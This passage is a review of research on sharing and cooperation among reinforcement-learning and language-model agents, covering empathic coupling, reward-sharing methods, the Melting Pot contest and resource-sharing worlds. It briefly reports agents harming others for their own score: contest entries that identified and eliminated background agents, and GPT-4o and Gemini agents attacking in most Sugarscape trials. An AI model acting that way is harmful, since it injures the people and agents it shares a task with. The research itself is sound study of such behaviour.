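Yoshida and Man (2024) first described the food-sharing environment in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. One agent, the possessor, either eats food or passes it to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3.00. An agent that doesn't receive food goes from high to low with probability 0.1 per step and then stays low until it eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

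An uncoupled possessor has no reason to pass food. If it eats at every step, its energy stays high and its drive stays constant, so its reward is 0 from then on. The episode ends when the partner starves, but this doesn't reduce the possessor's total reward because it wasn't earning any more anyway. Eating remains the best action even if the possessor can observe the partner's energy. In Mazzolini and Celani's game, by contrast, a selfish player benefits from keeping its partner fed because the partner may be the next to gather.

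Coupling changes the possessor's drive to

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

Feeding a hungry partner now reduces the possessor's own drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. A well-fed possessor that passes the food risks becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. If only the next step counts, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to make passing worthwhile. The threshold is this low because a full possessor gains little from another meal.

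Observation does help once the possessor is coupled to its partner. A coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man also gave each agent a visible "expression" produced by its energy, and the possessor learned to infer energy from expressions by observing its own. In a small corridor where it had to carry food to its partner, a coupled possessor that made these inferences kept the pair alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for one that could see or interpret the partner's expression but wasn't coupled.

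In the largest environment, both agents can gather food, and either may have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Even a selfish agent might benefit from keeping its partner alive to rescue it later, yet uncoupled agents didn't learn to help. A likely explanation is that accidents were too rare. They happen with probability 0.0005 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so an agent has only about a 5% chance of an accident within its 100-step horizon. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selfish agents would refuse to help if they needed rescue more often.

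In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the comparison with a hand-written controller instead of a trained one. The controller plans by predicting its own future internal state. Its distress is the shortfall in its own energy plus $\lambda$ times the shortfall in its partner's. In a one-step task where the possessor has an energy of 0.55 and the partner 0.20, the best action switches from eating to passing at $\lambda \approx 0.91$.

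| | Possessor's final energy | Partner's final energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling (eats) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ (passes) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

Passing moves 0.25 units of energy from the possessor to its partner, which makes the outcome more equal but leaves the total unchanged. A simply benevolent agent would need to put a weight of 1 on its partner's outcome to make such a gift, so a threshold just below 1 is not surprising.

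Sanyal also built a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. With low energy costs, the agent fetched food and passed it on at every coupling strength he tested from 0.25 to 1. The agent ended with 0.605 instead of 0.745, and the partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02, so here the pair's total rose. With medium or high costs, the agent didn't help at any tested strength. Because his cost settings change energy use and the value of food together, the experiment can't show which of the two prevents helping.

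Cutting the coupling, or feeding in the wrong partner's energy, also stopped the helping, which confirms that the coupling caused it. Sanyal, like Yoshida and Man, found that observation alone has no effect, but his result follows from the design. As he acknowledges, without coupling the partner's state cannot affect how his controller scores an action. Yoshida and Man's agents could have learned to use the information, so their negative result is more informative.

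### Is moderate altruism best?

Several of these experiments did best at an intermediate setting, but how altruistic that setting makes an agent depends on the formula. At $a = 0.3$, Wei and colleagues' agents weigh their partner 2.3 times as much as themselves. At $w = 0.7$, Xu and colleagues' agents weigh each of the six others less than themselves, but the six together count 4.2 times as much as the agent does. Neither setting is moderate altruism in the everyday sense. Xu and colleagues' upper limit, $w = 1$, means equal concern for everyone, not complete selflessness.

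The preference itself also can't explain the low returns at equal weight. If every agent maximises the sum of rewards and learns to do it well, no other objective can produce a higher sum. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained to maximise the sum collected 40 apples, although agents in the same world could collect 120. The returns were low because the agents hadn't learned to maximise the sum well.

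Xu and colleagues point to credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to which reward. An agent that is rewarded for everyone's apples receives reward when others eat, whatever it was doing at the time. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of a benevolent agent's total signal is $1 + 6w^2$ times that of its own reward, where $w$ is here the weight on each other agent. This factor is 7 at $w = 1$, 3.9 at $w = 0.7$ and 2.5 at $w = 0.5$. Lowering the weight makes the signal easier to learn from but weakens the agent's reason to clean. The best compromise will depend on the algorithm, the number of agents and the length of training, and Xu and colleagues suggest trying newer algorithms on the sum of rewards.

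The same decline didn't appear in the Clean Up experiments of Willis and colleagues, where agents trained for far longer. Raising the weight each agent put on every other agent's outcome from 0.4 to 0.75 of the weight on its own left the collective return roughly level.

The choice of welfare measure can also change which agents do best. Among McKee and colleagues' uniform populations in Commons Harvest, 90° gave the highest collective return and 45° the highest equality. Mohamed and colleagues also report *Nash welfare*, roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which falls steeply if any agent gets very little. If five agents earn 300 each, Nash welfare is 300, but if one earns nothing and the others earn 375 each, it falls to about 114 even though the total is the same. In Clean Up, their most productive group had a Nash welfare of only 70, compared with 270 for the inequity-averse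 group that shared the work. Over all the settings they tried in tuning, choosing by collective return favoured agents that saw true rewards, while choosing by Nash welfare favoured agents that didn't.

Measures based on ratios also depend on what counts as zero. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a benevolent agent cooperates with a cooperator if $w$ is at least 1/3, and adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change this threshold. Under proportional fairness, the threshold is 0.16 if we add 1 to every payoff and 0.28 if we add 10. Giving agents a few free points at the start of each episode can therefore change how much altruism they seem to need.

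In most of these experiments, every agent in a group had the same kind of preference, so the results don't show how a benevolent agent would do among selfish ones. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a benevolent agent also cooperates with a defector if $w$ is at least 1/3, since $0 + 4w$ is then at least $1 + w$. The threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is also 1/3, so any weight large enough for that lets a defector get 4 points from every meeting while the benevolent agent gets none.

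Inequity aversion does better in theory. With $\beta$ above 1/4, an agent in this game cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, because the guilt penalty applies only when it is ahead. But in Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues found that guilt sustained cooperation only when the whole group had it, and they describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

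## Agents whose giving depends on the partner

An agent that helps whatever its partner does gives the partner no reason to help in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the partner always gains 1 point by defecting.

Suppose instead that the agent is more likely to cooperate in the next round if its partner cooperated in this one, and call the difference in probability $q$. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 point now. The agent's cooperation is worth 3 points to it, so it gains $3\gamma q$ in the next round, and cooperating pays if

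$$q > \frac{1}{3\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of 34 percentage points is enough. An agent that responds this strongly also loses less to a partner that never cooperates.

Two methods from 2024 train agents to adjust their behavior to each partner. LASE agents vary how much reward they share with each partner, while Reciprocators return help and harm through their ordinary moves in the game.

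### LASE

Kong, Huang and colleagues describe LASE in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. LASE is a form of reward sharing, so agents transfer no food. At each step, an agent sets its gift to each partner as follows.

1. It estimates what the partner can see, using a network that converts its own view into the partner's.
2. It predicts the partner's action from that view. The network that makes the prediction learns from the agent's own rewards, so it starts from what the agent itself would do in the partner's place.
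3. It compares the return it expects after the partner's actual action with the average return it would expect if the partner acted as predicted. Everyone else's actions stay the same in this comparison.
4. It converts the difference into a share of its reward.

With $N$ agents, the share that agent $i$ gives to partner $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a'_j}\hat\pi_j(a'_j)\,Q_i(a_{-j},a'_j)}{(N-1)\,(Q_i^{\max}-Q_i^{\min})}.$$

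Here $Q_i(a)$ is the return agent $i$ expects after everyone's actual actions $a$, $\hat\pi_j$ is its prediction of $j$'s behaviour, and $Q_i^{\max}$ and $Q_i^{\min}$ are the returns it expects after $j$'s most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

Suppose an agent has one partner, which can either clean a river or eat. The agent expects a return of 10 if the partner cleans and 4 if it eats. It predicts that the partner will clean with probability 0.25, so its average expected return is 5.5. If the partner cleans, the agent gives it (10 − 5.5)/6 = 75% of its reward for that step. If the partner eats, the agent gives it nothing.

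If the agent had predicted cleaning with probability 0.9, the gift would have been only 10%. LASE therefore rewards *unexpected* help, and a cooperator whose behaviour it predicted perfectly would get nothing. Kong and colleagues compare this to the pleasure people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. The predictions reduce how much reward agents give away, but they are not essential to cooperation. When the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for every action, agents in Clean Up gave away 46% of their reward instead of 35%, and performance was only slightly worse.

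In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while independent learners settled on defection. The dilemma was mild, because an agent that cooperated lost 0.2 points and gave its partner 1.2. The game's self-interest level is 0.86, so agents would cooperate if they shared a seventh of their rewards.

The researchers also tested LASE in four games on maps, with five random seeds each. LASE agents earned at least as much as independent learners and inequity-averse agents in every game. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did better than LASE agents in three of the games, including a four-agent version of Clean Up.

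In the Clean Up run that the paper shows in detail, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing. It received the most gifts, but these gave it credit for its work during training, not food. The paper reports an equality of 0.80 for LASE and 0.50 for agents that maximise the group's total. Equality among four agents can't exceed 0.75 when one of them gets nothing, so if that run is typical, the 0.80 must include the gifts.

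### What LASE does with a partner that never cooperates

Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent into Clean Up with three scripted partners. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the most to the cleaner and stopped giving to the partner that always went for apples.

In a second test, the LASE agent's three partners were independent learners. Four such learners on their own earn almost nothing, because none of them cleans. After 30,000 episodes with the LASE agent, one of the three had learned to clean in return for gifts, and the other agents ate the apples. When the researchers replaced the LASE agent with one that maximised the group's total reward, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing, and its partners had no reason to help.

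LASE has limited power over a defector. It can withhold gifts from an agent that only eats, but that agent can still eat the apples that grow because others clean. Gifts can change a partner's behaviour only if the partner's learning algorithm counts them as reward, which a designer can't assume about agents built by someone else.

### Reciprocators

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) avoid this problem by having agents influence each other only through the game's own actions. Their method is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses actions partly for their effect on what other agents learn.

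Earlier forms of opponent shaping needed unusual access to the partner. LOLA (2018) calculates the partner's next learning step, which requires the partner's parameters or a model of them. MFOS (2022) trains against a partner whose learning it can restart many times. A Reciprocator only needs to observe every agent's actions and rewards.

It keeps a running balance of help and harm. Let $v^{\text{in}}$ be how much the partner's latest action raised the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with the partner's usual behaviour. Let $v^{\text{out}}$ be the same quantity in the other direction. The balance $B$ and the bonus $r^{\text{rec}}$, which the Reciprocator receives on top of its reward from the game, are

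$$B_t = B_{t-1} + v^{\text{in}}_t - v^{\text{out}}_t, \qquad r^{\text{rec}}_t = B_{t-1}\, v^{\text{out}}_t .$$

Suppose a partner's action raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, so the balance is 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 1.5, it earns a bonus of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the balance falls to 0.5. If the partner had instead lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the Reciprocator would earn the same bonus by lowering the partner's by 1.5. Each repayment brings the balance closer to zero, so neither rewards nor punishments go on forever.

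The table shows average rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where an average near −1 means mutual cooperation and one near −2 means mutual defection. The naive learner is an independent learner.

| Agent | Against Reciprocator | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against MFOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
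| LOLA | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
| MFOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

MFOS does best against a naive learner by exploiting it, but the pair earns −2.53 in total, while a Reciprocator and a naive learner earn −2.09 and split it almost equally. MFOS gains only a small advantage over a Reciprocator.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with eight seeds in Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of two colours. Each agent has its own colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour. Two Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. LOLA agents that had to model their partners earned about 2 in earlier work. Naive learners paired with a Reciprocator also came to prefer their own coins.

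Like LASE, a Reciprocator measures help against what it expects, and in some Prisoner's Dilemma runs this led to cycles of cooperation and defection. Once the naive learner cooperated reliably, its cooperation no longer counted as help and the bonus shrank. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner, the learner defected more, and the bonus grew again. Zhou and colleagues also set the bonus's weight relative to the game's reward by hand, and tested only pairs of agents.

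### Trust based on an agent's own outcomes

On a crowded map, an agent may not see who took the food. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose Emergent Trust Learning, in which an agent judges the others only by what happens to itself. Its trust $T$ lies between −1 and 1 and changes at each step by

$$\Delta T = \alpha\, s - \beta\, d + \kappa\,(\bar T - T),$$

where $s$ measures how favourable the latest outcome was and $d$ measures harm or unfairness. $\bar T$ is a long-run average of trust, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are fixed weights. When trust is above 0.5 and conditions look stable, the agent mostly follows what it has learned. Otherwise it experiments more.

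The Tower is the most relevant of the paper's three environments for food sharing. Four agents live on four floors, and a platform with 4 units of food stops at each floor from the top down. Each agent takes 0, 1 or 2 units, and after every round the agents move to random floors. An agent's reward is the food it eats, or −1 if it starves.

Over time, an agent averages 1 unit of food per round whether everyone takes 1 unit or everyone takes as much as possible, because in the second case the top two eat 2 units each and the bottom two eat nothing. Restraint therefore prevents starvation by keeping each agent's supply steady, as in risk pooling, but doesn't increase the total amount of food. A single greedy agent among three restrained ones gets 2 units on any of the top three floors and 1 on the lowest, an average of 1.75, so an agent gains from being greedy if nobody responds to it.

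Trust agents kept their success rate above 90%, while two textbook learning methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, never achieved stable cooperation. When the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the trust agents' success rate recovered to above 90% after about 3,000 episodes. But trust doesn't depend on identity, so a hungry agent that loses trust changes its behaviour towards everyone, including those who took only their share.

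The other two environments provide weaker evidence. In a grid world where harvested tiles need time to recover, agents with trust had fewer conflicts and left more food over 30 runs than agents using the same learner without trust. Both measures would also improve if agents gathered less.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 500 rounds per game, trust agents had the highest success rate against a mix of fixed strategies. Chen and colleagues count a game as a success if the agent averages more than 2.5 points per round. No agent can average more than 1 point against a partner that always defects, so this measure can't show how well an agent protects itself against one. The fixed strategies included Tit-for-Tat, which copies its partner's last move, but the paper doesn't compare trust agents with other learning methods that respond to partners, such as LASE. It gives the number of runs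 only for the grid world.

### Punishment that adapts to the partner

Agents can also make defection less rewarding by punishing it. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent can fine others by giving up some of its own reward. The agent first trains a network to find the actions by others that would most reduce its reward. It treats an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and it sets larger fines for actions with higher probabilities.

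The agent also tracks whether its fines work. It starts by punishing every defection it sees, then lowers the probability of punishing by the share of past periods in which the partner's defection did not fall. If defection did not fall in six of ten periods, the agent punishes 40% of defections.

In a public goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit, so keeping the unit gains it 0.4. A fine above 0.1 from each of the other four agents removes this gain. In training, agents needed a larger fine. They cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more even when the punisher lost as much as 1.4 by punishing, but at a fine of 0.2 they did so only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4.

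Tang and colleagues then tested the method on four maps with five seeds each. In Foraging, twelve agents gather berries worth 3 points each. Some agents can also take forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries to 1. The table shows the group's total reward from each game, excluding fines and the reward lost by imposing them.

| Game | Adaptive punishment | Untrained defection network | Always punishes defection |
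|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

In Foraging, none of the seven baselines stopped agents from taking the forbidden berries. The baselines included independent learners, LOLA and three other punishment methods. Punishment works only if it targets the right actions. In the Stag Hunt, four agents could earn 4 points in total by each catching a hare, but with an untrained network they earned almost nothing.

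Adapting the probability of punishment made hardly any difference when all agents used the method, since they soon stopped defecting. It mattered with a scripted partner that always defected, because the adaptive agent gradually stopped punishing it. This saves the punisher's reward, but it also means that a partner that keeps defecting for long enough escapes punishment. By contrast, when a LASE agent gives up on a defector, the defector loses the agent's gifts.

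### The Melting Pot protocol

Most of these experiments train and test agents with the same partners, or with a few simple scripted ones. Agents that learn together can adapt to each other's habits and then fail with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot, the suite that includes Gift Refinements, tests for this failure.

Each test scenario combines a *substrate* (the map and its rules) with a *background population* of fixed, pretrained agents. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, can train on the substrate without limit, but they meet the background agents only in the test and can't retrain there.

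In *visitor mode*, background agents outnumber focal agents, which tests whether a newcomer can adapt to an established group's habits. In *resident mode*, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. A population has to do well in both, because a strategy that works for one agent may fail when most of the group uses it.

The score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal agents alone. Agapiou and colleagues chose it partly because the collective return is always zero in the suite's purely competitive games. They rescale it so that 0 is the worst result among their baselines, usually agents acting at random, and 1 is the best, usually agents trained on the test scenario. They suggest recording the background agents' returns as a secondary measure, to check whether the focal agents harm others.

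This protocol would be a new test for the 2024 methods because no agent learns during a scenario. LASE's gifts of reward would therefore have no effect, and a Reciprocator could not change what its partner learns. Either agent could benefit only if it had already learned to respond to its partner's behaviour within a single episode.

In Agapiou and colleagues' experiments, with three runs per method, selfish agents generally scored higher than agents trained on the group's average reward. In Clean Up, however, only the agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random. The researchers conclude that to do well across the whole suite, a population would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

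### Seven kinds of company in Gift Refinements

The seven Gift Refinements scenarios show why. Each has six players, and the scenarios use three types of background agent. *Free givers* give tokens away whether or not anyone repays them, and eat the tokens they receive. *Consumers* eat everything and never give. *Refiners* pass on raw and once-refined tokens and eat only fully refined ones.

| Scenario | What earns the focal agents most |
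|---|---|
| One focal agent visits free givers | Accept gifts and eat them |
| One focal agent visits consumers | Forage and eat, never give |
| Free giver joins five focal agents | Accept its gifts, trade with each other |
| Consumer joins five focal agents | Trade with each other, never with the visitor |
| One focal agent visits four consumers and one giver | Find the giver and exchange gifts with it |
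| One focal agent visits refiners | Give tokens as well as accept them |
| Refiner joins five focal agents | Trade with anyone |

The next table compares unconditional policies for a focal agent that finds one raw token. The agent can eat the token or act as a refiner and give it to a random player. The table shows the total points the focal agents can expect from that token. These values follow from the token rules, which triple a gift up to twice, if background refiners also choose recipients at random.

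| Company | Eat at once | Refine with anyone | Choose the right partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting free givers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Visiting consumers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Visiting refiners | 1 | 1.8 | up to 9 |
| Five focal agents and one consumer | 1 | 5.8 | 9 |

Eating at once is best with free givers and with consumers, but gives up most of the possible reward in the other two cases. Refining with anyone does well in a mostly cooperative group but earns nothing among consumers. Giving away every token without eating would earn nothing in any of these cases.

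Simple reciprocity doesn't solve all seven scenarios either. An agent that repays every gift wastes tokens on free givers, which would have kept giving anyway. To get the highest score, an agent has to work out whether its partner's giving depends on being repaid, and exploit the partner if it doesn't.

A weakness of the focal per-capita return is that it rewards a visitor for eating the tokens it gets from a free giver, even though giving them back would earn the group more. The free giver's raw token becomes three when the visitor receives it, and the visitor earns 3 points by eating them. If the visitor gave them back, they would become nine, and the group would earn 9 points instead of 3.

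### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report what happened when outside teams competed under this protocol. The organisers chose four substrates:

- Clean Up
- a Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, in which players gather resources before they meet
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players prefer different berries but do better if they all plant one kind
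- Territory, in which nine players claim walls and can eliminate each other

Gift Refinements wasn't included.

More than 600 people took part. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios and then, for ten days, receive scores on 12 of the 51 held-out ones. They could not see the code of the background agents in the held-out scenarios. For the final ranking, the organisers ran 80 episodes per submission on all 51. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best earlier baseline.

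The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate, with no learning. In Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall at the start and lined up. At step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners, and they switched to eating if they saw enough other players cleaning. In Territory, each focal agent opened with a fixed sequence of moves, so any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background agent. The focal agents then attacked the background agents and took over their walls.

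The agents' behaviour depended mainly on whether the other player belonged to the same team. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one Territory episode, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the space. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns.

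Noise alone doesn't explain the teams' scores, because the intervals around them hardly overlapped and the ranking stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarter of episodes. Memorisation alone doesn't explain them either, because the teams were scored on held-out scenarios. But those scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones, and the organisers suspect that the two sets were more alike than they had intended. The top two teams also did very well on some substrates and badly on others, which fits careful tuning to particular games better than a general ability to cooperate.

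To separate these skills, the organisers labelled each scenario with features such as its substrate, its mode and whether it called for defence or flexibility. They then estimated eight abilities for each of eight teams. The winner was strong at visiting and defence but weakest of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The estimated abilities predicted results on unseen scenarios better than a team's average score did, with a mean squared error of 0.025 compared with 0.042 for the average. *Beyond the high score* (2025) also builds profiles of cooperative ability from the contest's results.

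Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests rank teams on each substrate separately, vary the scenarios more and use several measures of welfare. The last change would matter most for studying sharing, because a policy that raises its own return by eliminating its partners could no longer win on that return alone.

### Changing the world as well as the partners

Melting Pot is designed to keep each substrate's rules the same in training and testing, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would still share sensibly if food became scarcer or gifts less valuable. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot substrates and tests them on a sixth. But a new substrate changes the map, the goals and the payoffs at once, so a failure there wouldn't show which parameter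 caused it.

A more precise test would vary one parameter at a time and test each setting with different partners. In Gift Refinements, suppose a partner returns one token from a raw gift 40% of the time. If gifts triple, giving is worthwhile, because 40% is above the one-in-three threshold. If gifts only double, the threshold rises to one in two, and the agent should keep the token. An agent that has learned which partners to trust, but not how much a gift is worth, would treat this partner the same way in both cases and choose wrongly in one.

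## Language-model agents in resource-sharing worlds

A reinforcement learner learns the value of a gift by giving tokens away thousands of times, whereas a language model can read the exchange rate in its instructions. In principle, the language model could therefore distinguish a world where gifts triple from one where they double without training in either.

A language-model agent encounters incentives only as text. Its weights usually stay fixed during a test, so food or credits influence its choices only if it acts as if those rewards matter. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that nobody knows what models want, or whether they would want money if they had bank accounts. Models also have norms before the test begins, because their training data includes text about fishing quotas and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their developers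 have trained them to be helpful. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worry in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that when a test states the payoffs explicitly, a model may recall a cooperative strategy instead of working one out.

Language-model agents learn, if at all, from a record of earlier rounds in the prompt. A misread instruction can explain a failure to share, but poor credit assignment during training can't, because the agents aren't trained in the test world.

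### The Energy Society

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, July 2026) puts five small language models into an economy where writing uses up energy. Each of 30 rounds offers 12 jobs, exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. An agent can attempt one job, donate energy or stay idle. Agents that solve the same job split its reward. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until someone donates to it.

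Generating $T$ tokens uses $0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$ units of energy, where $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. For a thousand tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. Agents were prompted to maximise their own energy in one condition and the total energy of all agents in the other. The table shows averages over five runs. "Earned" means energy from jobs per unit used.

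| Model | Own-energy goal: rounds active | Earned | Total-energy goal: rounds active | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 |

Agents with the selfish goal never donated. The two larger models ran out of energy early, mostly because they wrote so much. At these per-token rates, the largest model's energy use corresponds to about 10,000 tokens per round and Gemma's to about 4,000. With the collective goal, 29% of Gemma's actions were donations, and nearly all donations in the group went to the two larger models.

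These gifts probably worked against the goal that prompted them. A donation moves energy without adding any, and the largest model, which never donated, earned back only 0.36 units for each unit it spent. At that rate, the group lost almost two thirds of the energy given to revive it, and the donor gave up a job it could have attempted instead. Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's capacity to earn. Mazzolini and Celani's players feed each other for the same reason, but in their game a healthy partner always gathers more than it needs to stay healthy. Donations don't explain the whole decline, since Nemotron also attempted more hard jobs under the collective goal, with little success.

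When the researchers charged every model the same price per token, no agent shut down or donated under either goal. So the agents seem to have donated to rescue others rather than to even out energy, much as *osotua* partners give only to those in need. The uniform price also halved the smallest models' costs, which made the world richer as well as more equal.

#### Half as many jobs

Cutting the jobs from 12 to 6 gave mixed results. Under the selfish goal, the three small models still stayed active throughout. The 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. With only five runs and standard deviations of up to 9.5 rounds, neither change is strong evidence of an effect. Under the collective goal, both larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but Nemotron and Qwen3.5-4B now earned 1.27 and 1.28 units per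 unit spent. These two models chose hard jobs more often, solved more of them and spent less energy on deciding. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that a shorter list is easier to reason about.

A simpler reason scarcity did so little harm is that it was mild. Five agents attempting one job each need at most five jobs, and there were still six. Scarcity only reduced their choice, from four jobs at each difficulty to two. A harsher test would offer fewer jobs than agents, or pay less for each job.

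The experiment also does not test the window of abundance that Mazzolini and Celani predict, because a revived partner could benefit its donor only by donating back, and agents with the selfish goal hardly ever donated in any variant.

Agents normally saw a record of their last ten rounds, which partly served the purpose that training serves for a reinforcement learner. Without it, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of attempts under the selfish goal, apparently because agents could no longer see how often they had failed.

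#### Sugarscape

In Sugarscape, a much older simulation, agents gather sugar on a grid and die without it, so the scarce resource is food itself. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran a version with language models. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), when food was scarce, Claude models put sharing ahead of attacking, while under the default prompt GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Such large differences between models in the same world suggest that training matters at least as much as the food supply. However, a different prompt could well change the rates, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

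### Restraint on a shared lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests restraint rather than giving. Its agents harvest a renewable resource, then talk and reflect before harvesting again. Cassel and colleagues recount that most models of the time failed to sustain the resource. The models did better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. This shows that the 2024 models could act on the consequence of overharvesting once they had read it, but it is weak evidence about models today.

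In a study by Gupta and colleagues, ten villagers fish in a lake that holds at most 300 fish. Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to both that effort and the number of fish in the lake. Villagers eat a fixed amount every round and die if their balance falls below zero. They can fine each other, and they vote on a rule for the community. They see everyone's effort and payoff but are not given the formula that connects the two.

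If $R^+$ fish remain after the harvest, the stock grows by

$$r\,R^+\left(1-\frac{R^+}{300}\right),$$

with $r = 0.2$ in the scarce lake and 0.6 in the rich one. Growth is fastest when 150 fish remain. The scarce lake then produces 15 fish per round and the rich one 45, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager.

The researchers made villagers altruistic or selfish by giving each a one-line belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They ran altruistic, selfish and mixed groups ten times each, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the stock collapsed or any villager died, so a group could fail by taking too many fish or by taking so few that a villager starved.

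In the scarce lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer when they started altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early however they started. In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished too little to survive. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 in the rich lake, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's villagers cut their target effort to 0.6 and later raised it slightly, while GPT-4o's villagers kept telling each other to stay at 0.6 or lower.

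The starting belief on its own accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival in either lake, while the choice of model accounted for 6% in the scarce lake and 28% in the rich one.

For the larger models, scarcity favoured generosity, whereas in Mazzolini and Celani's game extreme scarcity favours keeping the food. The two results are compatible because fish left in the lake can breed, but splitting a meal that is too small for two leaves both players exhausted.

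Agreeing on a rule helped groups more than watching successful neighbours did. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from others lasted 18. Groups that could only vote lasted 27, and the vote-only groups that started selfish lasted 38. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish villagers who can see each other's payoffs copy whoever has just caught the most.

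### When helping costs nothing

An agent that keeps its food may do so because sharing would lower its payoff. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a control case in which sharing carries no penalty. Ten copies of one model work on tasks that each need four pieces of information, mostly held by other copies. A completed task earns its owner \$10,000, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so agents only have to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks. A script that does this completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

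To find out why models fall short, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests, a poor result should mean that agents don't answer them. If software answers all the requests, it should mean that agents ask for the wrong things or forget to submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the script's total, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Normal game | Software asks | Software answers |
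|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
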